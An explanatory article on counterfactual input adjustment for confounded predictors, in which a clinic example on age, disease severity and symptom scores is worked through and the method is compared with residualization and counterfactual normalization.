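# Counterfactual data generation for removing spurious associations from predictors trained on confounded data

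## Prediction from confounded data

Counterfactual data generation computes the inputs that would have appeared without the influence of a confounder, a third variable connected to both the inputs and the outcome. The predictor is then trained on these inputs and uses them to make predictions. This addresses a common fault of predictors fitted to observational records, which use any association between inputs and outcome, even though some of it may come from the confounder and hold only where the records were collected. The idea comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if something were different, and much of the work on it concerns medical diagnosis.

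Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the severity of a patient's disease (Y) from a symptom score (X). Severe disease raises the score, but so does old age (A), because older people do worse on the test whether or not they are ill. Older patients also tend to have more severe disease. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) uses these same three variables to explain the adjustment central to this subject.

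A model fitted to the clinic's records receives only the score, which doesn't show whether a high value comes from severe disease or from age. This hardly matters at the clinic, because older patients are sicker on average and a score raised by age still tends to belong to a sick patient. The fitted rule therefore gets part of its accuracy from age, although age is not among its inputs. At another hospital, the disease may work exactly the same way, but referral patterns may make most of the severe cases young. Older patients with mild disease still score high there, so the model rates them as severe, and it rates young patients with severe disease too low.

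Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) express this detour through the confounder as a formula in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. For features that the outcome does not affect, the prediction is a sum over the confounder's values. Each term multiplies the probability of that value given the features by the frequency of the outcome at that value. The first factor usually carries over to new data, but the second changes. In their example, a model looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, and one site's training notes were deliberately sampled from likely cases. When that site returns to its ordinary flow of patients, a model that can recognise the site from its notes, which may take only one characteristic acronym, will overestimate the probability that they mention substance abuse.

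A less obvious case comes from brain imaging, where people's movement in the scanner varies with age and leaves systematic traces in the images. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* that a supposed marker of brain ageing may therefore measure only head motion.

### Graphs, equations and the direction of the task

A causal graph represents such assumptions. Each variable is a node, each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The clinic's graph has three arrows: A → Y, A → X and Y → X.

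A structural causal model quantifies causal relationships by giving each variable an equation in terms of its direct causes and a noise term. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, stress that these equations describe the observed data and also determine how the system behaves under intervention. One can change a single equation, leave the others alone and recompute. Deleting age from the equation for the symptom, while keeping the patient's severity and noise the same, gives a counterfactual input, X_c.

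A path in a graph can follow arrows in either direction, and it is active if it transmits association. The path X ← A → Y is active because the common cause A makes X and Y associated. A path is not active if two of its arrows point into the same variable, as in A → S ← Y, where S is called a collider.

A variable A is a confounder of X and Y if one active path leads from A to X without passing through Y, and another leads from A to Y without passing through X. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) takes this definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Textbooks often define a confounder more simply as a cause of both variables. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) does too, and says in a note that this is a simplification. Pearl's wider definition matters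 here because A can have an active path to Y without either one causing the other.

The spurious association is the part of the association between X and Y that runs through A. It can still be useful for prediction. Yellow fingertips may well predict gum disease, as Bashir and colleagues point out, though they don't cause it. A forecaster can rely on this sign for as long as smoking keeps causing both.

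The direction of the arrow between X and Y also matters. In a causal task the inputs cause the outcome; in an anticausal task the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. Schölkopf and colleagues drew this distinction for machine learning. Their standard example of an anticausal task is reading handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) offer a practical test. If editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label, the image causes the label. Editing a scan could change the tumour outline a radiologist draws on it, so predicting the outline is a causal task. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anticausal. The direction depends on the label, not the kind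 of image. If the label is instead a doctor's judgement of "benign" or "suspicious" from looking at the same photograph, the task is causal. Some tasks are hard to classify, such as predicting labels taken from radiology reports, because the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

Chaibub Neto's adjustment is for anticausal tasks, where X is a function of both Y and A, and one can remove A's contribution to X while keeping Y's.

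### Selection bias

Selection bias from the way a hospital acquires its patients can create an association between age (A) and disease severity (Y) even if neither affects the other. Let S record whether a person enters the dataset. If age and severity both affect S, then S is a collider. The dataset contains only people who entered it, which holds S fixed and opens the path A → S ← Y.

The way people are selected into a dataset can create an association that doesn't exist in the population. In a hypothetical population of 400, half the people are over 65 and half are severely ill, with no relation between the two, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. A registry that enrols anyone who is over 65 or severely ill misses only the 100 who are younger and mildly ill. Half of its older members are severely ill, but all of its younger members are, so youth is associated with severity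 in the registry though not in the population. Epidemiologists have known the hospital version of this for decades as Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes how a sample of hospital patients shows negative associations between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population.

The association can also go the other way, and it can differ between hospitals. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of two hospitals, each the best equipped in its city for severe cases. Hospital A is in a mostly white city, and its records contain an excess of white patients with severe disease. Hospital B is in a mostly non-white city, and its records contain an excess of non-white patients with severe disease. A classifier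 that has learned the association in Hospital A's records will encounter the opposite association at Hospital B.

In this example, selection creates a new association between race and severity only if the two interact in their effect on admission. If the chance of admission is one factor for race multiplied by another for severity, selection leaves the odds ratio between them unchanged. They might interact because severely ill patients from the majority group reach the specialist hospital more readily than severely ill patients from other groups. This seems likely enough in practice, but it depends on referral habits, which may differ between cities, so associations created by selection are a poor basis for a predictor.

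### What stays fixed and what shifts

A method that corrects for changes between populations must assume that something stays the same. This is usually P(X | A, Y), the distribution of the inputs given the confounder and outcome, while P(A, Y), the joint distribution of confounder and outcome, may shift. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) explain that the first part of this assumption means that, among people with the same confounder value and outcome, brain images in the sample do not differ systematically from those in the population where the model will be used.

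For demographic confounders in diagnosis, it is plausible that P(A, Y) changes between populations while P(X | A, Y) stays the same. Chaibub Neto argues this with sex as the confounder and disease severity (mild or severe) as the outcome. P(A, Y) shifts whenever the classifier is used in a population where sex and severity are more or less strongly associated, which selection often causes. P(X | A, Y) shifts only if men with severe disease have physiologically different symptoms at the new hospital than at the old one. Schölkopf and colleagues argue more generally that there is no reason to expect the process that turns causes into effects to change merely because the mix of causes has changed.

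The assumption can fail under two kinds of shift that Castro and colleagues describe. In acquisition shift, a new scanner or protocol changes the image of the same anatomy. In manifestation shift, the disease itself appears differently in the body, which they say cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about the form of the difference. Referral can also violate the assumption. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ultrasound clinics that receive patients at different stages of disease because their referral policies differ, so the same diagnosis looks different from place to place. The assumption is fairly safe for age and sex in a diagnostic study, but much less so for an imaging project that will later use new equipment.

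*When Shift Happens* (2025) also studies shifting confounders but holds a different quantity fixed. The confounder is hidden and its distribution changes between environments, while the joint distribution of inputs and outcome given the confounder stays the same. The distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the outcome and the relation between them can still all change at once. But this set-up keeps the link from confounder to outcome constant, whereas selection changes it.

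Under the working assumption, giving the model the patient's age as an extra input does not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X, A) is proportional to P(X | A, Y) times P(Y | A). Only the first factor is stable, so a model with access to age still relies on the old hospital's relation between age and severity.

### A running example

Numbers for the clinic make it possible to follow the later calculations exactly. Let all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so that covariances are also correlations, and let the noise terms be independent of one another and of A:

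Y = 0.6A + noise of variance 0.64

X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise of variance 0.35

A patient one standard deviation older than another has, on average, a severity 0.6 standard deviations higher. At equal severity, the older patient still scores 0.4 higher on the symptom. The noise variances bring each variable's total variance to 1. For X, severity contributes 0.25, age 0.16 and their covariance 0.24, which leaves 0.35 for noise.

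The covariance between symptom and severity follows from substituting the equation for X:

Cov(X, Y) = 0.5 × Var(Y) + 0.4 × Cov(A, Y) = 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74

Sewall Wright's path analysis gives the same answer from the graph by multiplying the coefficients along each active path and adding the products. The direct path Y → X contributes 0.50. The path X ← A → Y contributes 0.24, which is the spurious association and about a third of the total.

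A linear regression of severity on the raw score has a slope of 0.74, since both variables have variance 1. If two patients have equally severe disease but one is a standard deviation older, the older patient scores 0.4 higher, so the model wrongly rates that patient's disease as about 0.30 standard deviations worse. At the home clinic, rating older patients as sicker is reasonable because they are sicker on average there.

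The model may predict poorly in populations where age and severity are correlated differently. If the equation for X stays the same but this correlation is r instead of 0.6, the covariance between symptom and severity becomes 0.50 + 0.4r. It falls to 0.50 when age and severity are uncorrelated and to 0.26 when r is −0.6, but the model still applies the slope it learned from a covariance of 0.74. Only the 0.4r term changes, and the prediction error changes with it. The 0.50 comes from the disease itself and is the part worth keeping. This split is the same whether age causes severe disease, selection produced the association, or both contributed.

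### When to leave the confounding in

Adjustment has a price, and sometimes it buys nothing. Chaibub Neto concedes the point: if the confounder's effects are the same in training and in use, and if they strengthen the association between inputs and outcome, then strictly speaking one should not adjust. In the running example the raw score accounts for about 55 per cent of the variance in severity. With age's direct effect removed it accounts for about 42 per cent. A clinic that will only ever see patients like its past ones would give up those 13 points for no return. It would do better to add age as an input, which brings the figure to 56 per cent. (If age lowered the score instead of raising it, the two paths would partly cancel, and removing the confounder's effect would improve predictions even at home.)

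Rao and colleagues call a variable a confound only if it affects the images and its association with the target in the sample misrepresents the population of interest. If the sample is representative, age is just an informative variable. The graphical definition has no such condition, so a variable can be a confounder on the graph even when a sensible analyst would not correct for it.

Jones and colleagues contrast two kinds of dataset. In the first, brain scans show signs of age, which is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. That association will persist when a model moves from the laboratory to the ward, so forcing the model to ignore signs of age would discard clinically meaningful information. In the second, a dataset of skin lesions, race is associated with disease only because patients of different races had unequal access to a dermatology clinic. Their rule of thumb is to imagine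 the setting where the model will be used and ask whether the pathway linking the attribute to the disease would still exist there. Answering this requires knowing how patients came to be in the dataset, because both kinds of dataset can show the same pattern of associations.

In a middle case, the new population differs from the old one in a known way. Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that if a hospital knows how sex and disease are associated among its future patients, it can resample the training data to match. Counterfactual inputs are for the harder case, in which the population shifts in a direction nobody can predict.

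Adjusting for a confound may not improve predictions, even when there is a real shift between training and test data. Rao and colleagues trained models on deliberately biased samples of brain scans and tested them on unbiased ones. One task was to predict a cognitive score, with sex as the confound, and the other was to predict age, with scanning site as the confound. They tried regressing the confound out of the images, adding it as a predictor, and reweighting the training cases. Across the two datasets, none of these methods was more accurate than a model that ignored the confounding. The study did not test counterfactual inputs, so the result is not direct evidence against them, but it is a reason not to assume that correctly identifying confounding will immediately lead to better predictions.

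## How the counterfactual inputs are computed

In the running example, the symptom score contains 0.4 times the patient's age, and the counterfactual input is the score without that term. The clinic must estimate the 0.4 from its records. Chaibub Neto does this by fitting one linear regression for each input to the training data, where the outcome is available.

Write γ for the effect of the outcome on the input, θ for the direct effect of the confounder on the input, and W for the noise. The clinic's equation for the score is then X = γY + θA + W, with γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.4. A hat marks an estimate. The calculation has three steps:

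1. Regress X on A and Y together by least squares. This gives γ̂ and θ̂.
2. Compute each patient's residual, Ŵ = X − γ̂Y − θ̂A, which is the part of the score that neither severity nor age accounts for.
3. Rebuild the input from the outcome and the residual, without the confounder term: X_c = γ̂Y + Ŵ.

Substituting the second line into the third gives

X_c = γ̂Y + (X − γ̂Y − θ̂A) = X − θ̂A

The first form contains Y, but a patient's own severity cancels out in the second, so the calculation doesn't add the answer to the input. The outcome is used only in the regression that estimates θ̂. With several confounders, one subtracts each confounder's value times its own coefficient.

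The regression has to include the outcome because older patients are sicker. If the clinic regressed the score on age alone, the coefficient would also include the effect of their more severe disease and would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Subtracting 0.7A is residualization, which removes some of the disease signal along with the effect of age.

An invented patient is 1.5 standard deviations older than average and has a severity of 0.4 and a symptom score of 1.2. If the clinic has enough records to estimate the coefficients exactly, the patient's residual is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4, and the counterfactual score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6. Subtracting the age term directly from the symptom score gives the same answer, 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

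A second patient has the same severity, 0.4, and the same residual, but is one standard deviation younger than average. This patient's score is 0.2, but the counterfactual score is again 0.6. The model fitted to raw scores has a slope of 0.74 and predicts severities of 0.89 for the older patient and 0.15 for the younger one. A model fitted to counterfactual scores has a slope of 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, and predicts 0.50 for both.

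Because age has mean 0 in this example, X_c is the score the patient would have had at average age, with the same disease and the same noise. If the clinic instead recorded age in years and subtracted θ̂ times that, X_c would be the score at age zero. This does no harm, because it shifts every patient's score by the same amount and the model's intercept absorbs the shift.

Least squares recovers the coefficients in large samples if the true equation is linear and the regression includes every confounder. The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed. There must be more patients than regressors, and Chaibub Neto also assumes that the regressors are not too closely correlated. In the running example, 1,000 patients give θ̂ a standard error of about 0.02. If age and severity had a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.6, with the same noise, the standard error would be about 0.06, because there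 would be few older patients with mild disease or young patients with severe disease to compare.

Selection bias does not distort this regression if admission depends only on age and severity. The regression compares the scores of patients with the same severity but different ages, and such selection changes the number of these patients but not their scores.

### Pearl's three steps and the changed middle one

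The algorithm adapts a general procedure for computing counterfactuals. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls its steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise terms from what actually happened. Action changes the model to fit the hypothetical condition. Prediction then recomputes the variable of interest from the changed model and the inferred noise.

Pearl illustrates why abduction matters with a game in which a player wins a dollar by correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. Heads and tails are equally likely to win, so an experiment comparing the two guesses would show no effect. But a player who has won knows that the other guess would have lost, because the player can infer from the win how the coin fell.

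The residual in the clinic example has the same role as the coin. Our older patient scored 0.4 higher than age and severity would predict, and the counterfactual score keeps that 0.4. Leaving out the residuals would also make every rebuilt score equal 0.5Y, an exact rescaling of the outcome, so the model would learn to rely entirely on symptom scores.

Chaibub Neto keeps Pearl's abduction and prediction steps but changes the action step. Pearl's action replaces a variable's whole equation with a constant. Setting everyone's age to 60, for example, changes everything downstream of age, including disease severity. Chaibub Neto instead removes age from the causes in the equation for X. Only the arrow A → X disappears, so age keeps its real value and effect on severity. He describes the result as a world with different laws, whereas Pearl's action produces a world in which somebody acted differently.

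In causal inference, a change to a single arrow is called an edge intervention. Yao and Evans (2022), in *Regression Identifiability and Edge Interventions in Linear Structural Equation Models*, illustrate how this differs from an intervention on a variable, using patients who receive two treatments, where the second depends on their response to the first. Giving everybody the second treatment is an intervention on the variable, and it deletes every arrow into it. A shortage of the drug might only weaken the link between a patient's response and the second treatment, which is an edge intervention.

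Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) point out in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* that one can also effectively remove a single arrow by setting a variable to a reference value for one of its effects while keeping its real value for the others. In the linear clinic, entering any fixed age into the score equation gives the same X_c apart from a constant. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) explains that such a change reduces to an ordinary intervention on the variable only if no conflicting values of that variable enter the calculation. The clinic's change fails this condition because the score equation uses a fixed age and the severity equation uses the real one.

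Subbaswamy and colleagues rank methods for making predictions stable by how precisely they remove unwanted paths. Adding a variable to the conditioning set is the least precise method and can open unwanted paths as well as close them. Pearl's intervention deletes every arrow into a variable, so applying it to the symptom score X would remove Y → X along with A → X and leave nothing to predict from. Computing a counterfactual can remove A → X while keeping Y → X.

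### The two worlds

A single graph can show both the actual and counterfactual worlds. The left side shows the clinic as it is, with arrows A → Y, A → X and Y → X. The right side is a copy in which X_c replaces X and the arrow from age to the score is missing, leaving A → Y and Y → X_c. Three noise terms, one each for age, severity and the score, are drawn in the middle, and each has an arrow to its variable on both sides. Age and severity have the same equations and the same noise in both worlds, so their values are identical and only the score differs.

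| | Actual world | Counterfactual world |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Severity | 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Score | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6 |

Balke and Pearl introduced this double graph, the twin network, in 1994. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes the problem that the twin network addresses, which is that abduction can require a lot of computation because initially independent noise terms usually become dependent given the evidence. The clinic avoids this problem in its training data because it has recorded age, severity and the score, so it can find each patient's noise by subtraction. Here the twin network only illustrates the calculation.

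Yao and Evans derive formulas for what happens to variances and covariances when an arrow disappears from a linear model, and these give a check on the whole construction. Deleting an arrow of strength θ from A to X lowers the covariance of X with Y by θ × Cov(A, Y). In the clinic this is the spurious 0.24, and what remains is 0.50, exactly γ. The variance of the score changes from Var(X) to

Var(X) − 2θ × Cov(A, X) + θ² × Var(A) = 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.16 = 0.60

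Dividing 0.50² by 0.60 gives the 42 per cent of the variance in severity that the adjusted score accounts for.

The same formulas give a covariance between X_c and age of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the counterfactual score still rises with age. It should, because older patients are sicker and the score reflects their disease. The adjustment removes only age's direct effect on the score, so the remaining association with age does not mean the adjustment has failed.

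### Why the outcome must stay as it is

Making everyone in the clinic the same age, or removing the effect of age on disease, would also eliminate the spurious association. But Chaibub Neto shows that neither change gives the right covariance, because both alter the outcome.

Let φ be the effect of age on severity, so that Y = φA + U, where U is the noise in severity. Since A and Y have variance 1 and U is independent of A,

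1 = Var(Y) = φ² + Var(U), and so Var(U) = 1 − φ²

First, set everyone's age to a fixed value a. Severity becomes Y* = φa + U, and the score becomes X* = γY* + θa + W. The terms containing a are constants and W is independent of Y*, so

Cov(X*, Y*) = γ × Var(Y*) = γ × Var(U) = γ(1 − φ²)

If age varies but no longer affects severity, severity is Y* = U and the score is X* = γU + θA + W. Age and W are independent of U, so the covariance is again γ × Var(U) = γ(1 − φ²).

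Deleting age's effect on the score instead leaves Y unchanged, with a variance of 1, so the covariance between the score and Y is Cov(γY + W, Y) = γ. In the clinic, φ is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 under each of the two alternatives and 0.50 under the deletion.

The effect of disease on symptoms is 0.5 in all of these worlds. The covariance shrinks because severity varies less once age stops contributing to it. This would hardly matter in a study of how disease causes symptoms, since the slope of the score on severity doesn't change, but removing age's contribution to severity gives a predictor the wrong labels. If everyone had average age, our older patient's severity would be −0.5 instead of 0.4. The clinic has to treat the disease the patient actually has, so it can't use a model that predicts the milder disease the patient would have had at another age.

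### Inputs that affect one another

Real datasets have many inputs, and some of them cause others. Chaibub Neto shows that in a linear model, the analyst can delete the causal arrows from the confounder without first drawing every arrow among the inputs, because one can rewrite the equations to move the relations among inputs into the noise terms.

Suppose the clinic also records a fatigue score, X₂, and that the original symptom, now X₁, makes fatigue worse:

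X₁ = 0.5Y + 0.4A + U₁

X₂ = 0.3X₁ + 0.2Y + 0.1A + U₂

Substituting the first equation into the second removes X₁ from the right-hand side:

X₂ = 0.35Y + 0.22A + (0.3U₁ + U₂)

The 0.22 is the sum of age's direct effect on fatigue, 0.1, and its effect through the symptom, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The new noise term contains U₁, so it correlates with the noise in X₁. This correlation accounts for any association between the two inputs that does not come from age or severity.

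Matrices do the same for any number of inputs. Put the effects of inputs on one another in a matrix B and stack the inputs in a vector X. The equations become X = BX + γY + θA + U, where γ, θ and U are now vectors too. Moving BX to the left and inverting gives X = (I − B)⁻¹(γY + θA + U), where I is the identity matrix. For the clinic,

```
B = | 0    0 |      (I − B)⁻¹ = | 1    0 |
    | 0.3  0 |                  | 0.3  1 |
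```

Multiplying the inverse of I − B by the direct effects of age, (0.4, 0.1), gives (0.4, 0.22). Multiplying it by the direct effects of severity, (0.5, 0.2), gives (0.5, 0.35). The inverse always exists. A causal graph has no loops, so one can order the inputs with causes before effects. In that order, I − B is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1.

The clinic doesn't need to know B to use this result. It regresses each input on age and severity, which directly estimates the age coefficients, 0.4 for the symptom and 0.22 for fatigue. Subtracting 0.22A from fatigue gives 0.35Y + 0.3U₁ + U₂. An analyst who knew the whole graph would get the same value by deleting both arrows from age and recomputing the symptom, then fatigue. Chaibub Neto proves that the covariance between each counterfactual input and the outcome equals the outcome's total effect on that input,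 which is 0.5 for the symptom and 0.35 for fatigue.

Each regression has to exclude the other inputs. If the clinic added X₁ to the regression for fatigue, the coefficient on age would be 0.1, and subtracting 0.1A would leave 0.12A in the adjusted score.

The same rewriting works when some confounders affect others. If a confounder has no effect on an input, its coefficient will approach zero as the sample grows, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which confounders affect which inputs. But the analyst must still know that the outcome causes the inputs, and must be able to tell confounders from variables that the disease itself affects.

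### Mediators

A mediator is a variable on a causal path from the outcome to an input. Suppose that the disease disturbs patients' sleep (M), poor sleep raises the symptom score, and older people sleep worse anyway:

M = 0.5Y + 0.25A + noise

X = 0.3Y + 0.3A + 0.4M + noise

The clinic records sleep but doesn't use it as an input to the model. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise, so this is the running example in more detail. The disease's total effect of 0.5 is a direct effect of 0.3 plus an effect through sleep of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

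The recipe now offers a choice. The clinic regresses the score on age, sleep and severity, keeps the residual Ŵ, and adds back only the terms it wants:

| Association to keep | Counterfactual input | Covariance with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of disease | X − 0.3A − 0.4M | 0.30 |
| Effect of disease through sleep | 0.4(M − 0.25A) + Ŵ | 0.20 |
| Total effect of disease | X − 0.4A | 0.50 |
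| Direct path through age | 0.3A + Ŵ | 0.18 |

For the effect through sleep, the clinic must first remove age's influence on sleep, using a separate regression of M on A and Y. For the total effect, it leaves sleep out of the regression, so the method works even if nobody recorded it. The version that keeps only the path through age is useless for diagnosis, but Chaibub Neto suggests using it as a warning, to show how much a sensitive attribute can influence a model's predictions even when it isn't one of the inputs.

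The covariances for the direct effect, the effect through sleep and the direct path through age add up to 0.68, but the raw total is 0.74. The missing 0.06 comes from the path X ← M ← A → Y, because age affects sleep as well as severity. Chaibub Neto's path-by-path formula for this graph leaves out that term. The omission doesn't affect the adjusted inputs for the disease's effects, but the version built to isolate confounding understates it, at 0.18 instead of 0.24.

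As with a confounder, whether to remove a mediator depends on whether its links will hold elsewhere. If M were a painkiller that doctors prescribe for severe disease, its relation to severity would depend on local prescribing habits, and the direct effect would be the safer basis for prediction. Disturbed sleep is probably a stable consequence of the disease, so removing it would waste information. With sleep scaled to variance 1, the input that keeps only the direct effect explains about 25 per cent of the variance in severity, while the input that keeps the total effect explains 42 per cent. A clinic that mistook sleep for a confounder would lose this predictive accuracy without knowing it.

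The rule that the outcome must not change is easier to satisfy with mediators than with confounders. In a graph with a mediator and no confounder, one could also isolate the direct effect by giving everyone the same sleep or by deleting the disease's effect on sleep, because neither would change severity. Deleting the arrow from sleep to the score is still simplest, since only the score needs recomputing.

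### Counterfactual normalization

*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018), published two years before Chaibub Neto's papers, proposed a closely related method that starts from a complete causal graph. Its example is screening for meningitis, which can lower blood pressure. Beta blockers, a type of heart drug, also lower blood pressure. Smoking raises the risk of both meningitis and heart disease, but the hospital hasn't recorded who smokes. Doctors differ in how readily they prescribe beta blockers to smokers, so the association between the drug and meningitis varies between hospitals.

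The method first searches the graph for unstable paths, which are paths to the outcome that pass through an unobserved variable or a selection variable. It drops every input that has an active unstable path. It drops beta blockers first, because of the path beta blockers ← smoking → meningitis. Once beta blockers are no longer an input, blood pressure also has an active unstable path, through beta blockers and smoking, so the method drops it too, leaving the model with no inputs.

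The second stage recovers some of the lost information by adding a new variable to the graph, the blood pressure the patient would have had without the drug. Meningitis affects this variable but beta blockers don't, so the model can safely use it. Subbaswamy and Saria assume that the drug's effect adds to the other effects on blood pressure, without interactions, and estimate it by fitting an equation for blood pressure. In their linear experiment, they regress blood pressure on meningitis and beta blockers, then subtract the estimated effect of the drug. This is the same subtraction as X − θ̂A, and Chaibub Neto confirms that the two methods give identical results on the simple graph in his experiments.

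Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on two simulated hospitals where a chronic condition was associated with the disease in opposite directions. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. For a model using raw blood pressure, the chronic condition and the time since treatment, this probability fell from 0.95 at the first hospital to 0.80 at the second. A model using only the adjusted blood pressure scored 0.96 at the first and 0.97 at the second.

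They also used real records of 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. The main input was a measure of clotting. To create selection bias, they discarded 90 per cent of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds rare cases without raising many false alarms. The adjusted model scored lower than the ordinary one on patients selected in the same way (0.38 against 0.45), but higher on unselected patients (0.30 against 0.24). This is good evidence that the adjustment can work on real clinical measurements, but it doesn't show how often natural shifts take this form, because all the patients came from one hospital and the researchers made the shift themselves.

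The method depends on accurate estimates of the counterfactual inputs. When Subbaswamy and Saria added increasing amounts of random error to the counterfactual blood pressures in the simulation, the adjusted model eventually did worse at the second hospital than a model that also used the unstable inputs. Large enough errors hide the disease's effect on blood pressure as well as the drug's.

Chaibub Neto regards the need for a complete graph as the main drawback of counterfactual normalization. He is surely right for a dataset with hundreds of inputs, since few analysts could draw such a graph with any confidence. But the graph can also reveal a problem that his regression would miss. Suppose smoking is associated with beta blockers and also lowers blood pressure directly. Counterfactual normalization would find an unstable path that enters blood pressure through an unobserved cause, and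 would leave blood pressure out of the model. The regression would still produce a coefficient for beta blockers, but it would be mixed with the effect of smoking, and nothing in the output would show this.

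## How counterfactual inputs differ from regression residuals

Residualization, the usual way to remove a confounder from the inputs, regresses each input on the confounder alone and uses the residual, X_r, as the new input. In the clinic example, it subtracts 0.7 times the patient's age instead of 0.4 times, and subtracting the extra 0.3 removes signs of disease that a diagnostic model needs.

### Why brain imaging researchers use residuals

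Residualization is especially common in brain imaging, where researchers train models to predict a diagnosis or a trait from scans that can also be affected by age, sex, head size and movement. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, describe it as perhaps the most common way to control for such variables. Researchers fit a linear regression on the confounders for each voxel, a small cube of the image, and keep the residuals. The paper's grey-matter images had 412,473 voxels, so a full correction takes that many regressions.

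The alternatives have drawbacks. Researchers can recruit people so that the confounder and the target are unrelated, but they learn a participant's brain size only after the scan, and clinical samples are often too small to choose from. They can also drop participants until the association disappears. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of muscle strength, which differs so much between men and women that matching the sexes on it would discard a large share of the strongest and weakest people. Adding the confounder as an input works in ordinary brain mapping, where the researcher wants one variable's coefficient with the others held constant. It doesn't help when the researcher wants to measure the model's accuracy, because a confounder that predicts the target will raise that accuracy.

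Residualization keeps every participant, works with any model and never uses the outcome. The software library *Julearn* offers it as a ready-made step, and *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* describes using it in every modelling pipeline.

Snoek and colleagues divide a scan's information about the target into what they call true signal, which is unrelated to the confounder, and a part shared with the confounder. Residualization removes all of the shared part. This suits a researcher who wants to show that a result comes from the brain and not from a confounder such as age. In diagnosis, however, the shared part includes real information about disease, because people of some ages are sicker than others.

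Residuals can also perform badly because of how researchers fit the regression. Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from the scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confounder. When they fitted the regression to the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy sometimes fell significantly below chance. Fitting it only on the training part of each split, then applying it to the held-out people, solved the problem. Later studies such as *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* use this method. Careful fitting does not solve the separate problem of losing disease signal.

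### What a regression on age alone removes

As before, φ is the effect of age on severity and U is the noise in severity, so that Y = φA + U. Substituting this into the equation for the symptom score gives

X = γ(φA + U) + θA + W = (θ + γφ)A + (γU + W)

U and W are independent of age, so a regression of the score on age alone estimates θ + γφ, which is the clinic's 0.7. Subtracting 0.7A leaves the first of these two inputs, and subtracting 0.4A leaves the second:

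X_r = γU + W

X_c = γY + W

U is how much sicker a patient is than usual for their age. The residual contains information about this part of severity only.

The residual is also a counterfactual score, but for a different change: it is the score a patient would have if their age were set to the average and their disease changed accordingly. A model trained on residuals therefore has to predict the patient's actual disease from the symptoms of a hypothetical disease.

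The counterfactual score's covariance with severity is γ, as the previous section showed. The residual's is smaller, because U varies less than severity does:

Cov(X_r, Y) = γ × Var(U) = γ(1 − φ²)

The best linear prediction from one input has a mean squared error of Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)²/Var(X). A predictor with an error of 1 does no better than guessing the average severity for everyone.

| | Raw score | Counterfactual score | Residual |
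|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of age subtracted | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Covariance with severity | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Variance | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Prediction error | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Covariance with age | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Partial correlation with age, given severity | 0.48 | 0 | −0.38 |

Removing age's direct effect on the score raises the error from 0.45 to 0.58. The further rise to 0.80 has no diagnostic benefit, because it comes from removing signs of disease.

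The two patients from the previous section both have a severity of 0.4. One is 1.5 standard deviations older than average and the other is one standard deviation younger. Their residuals are 1.2 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.15 and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.90. A model fitted to residuals has a slope of 0.32/0.51, or about 0.63, so it predicts 0.09 for the older patient and 0.56 for the younger one. With raw scores, the predictions were 0.89 and 0.15. Residualization therefore reverses the error, giving the younger patient the higher prediction. The counterfactual score gives both patients a prediction of 0.50.

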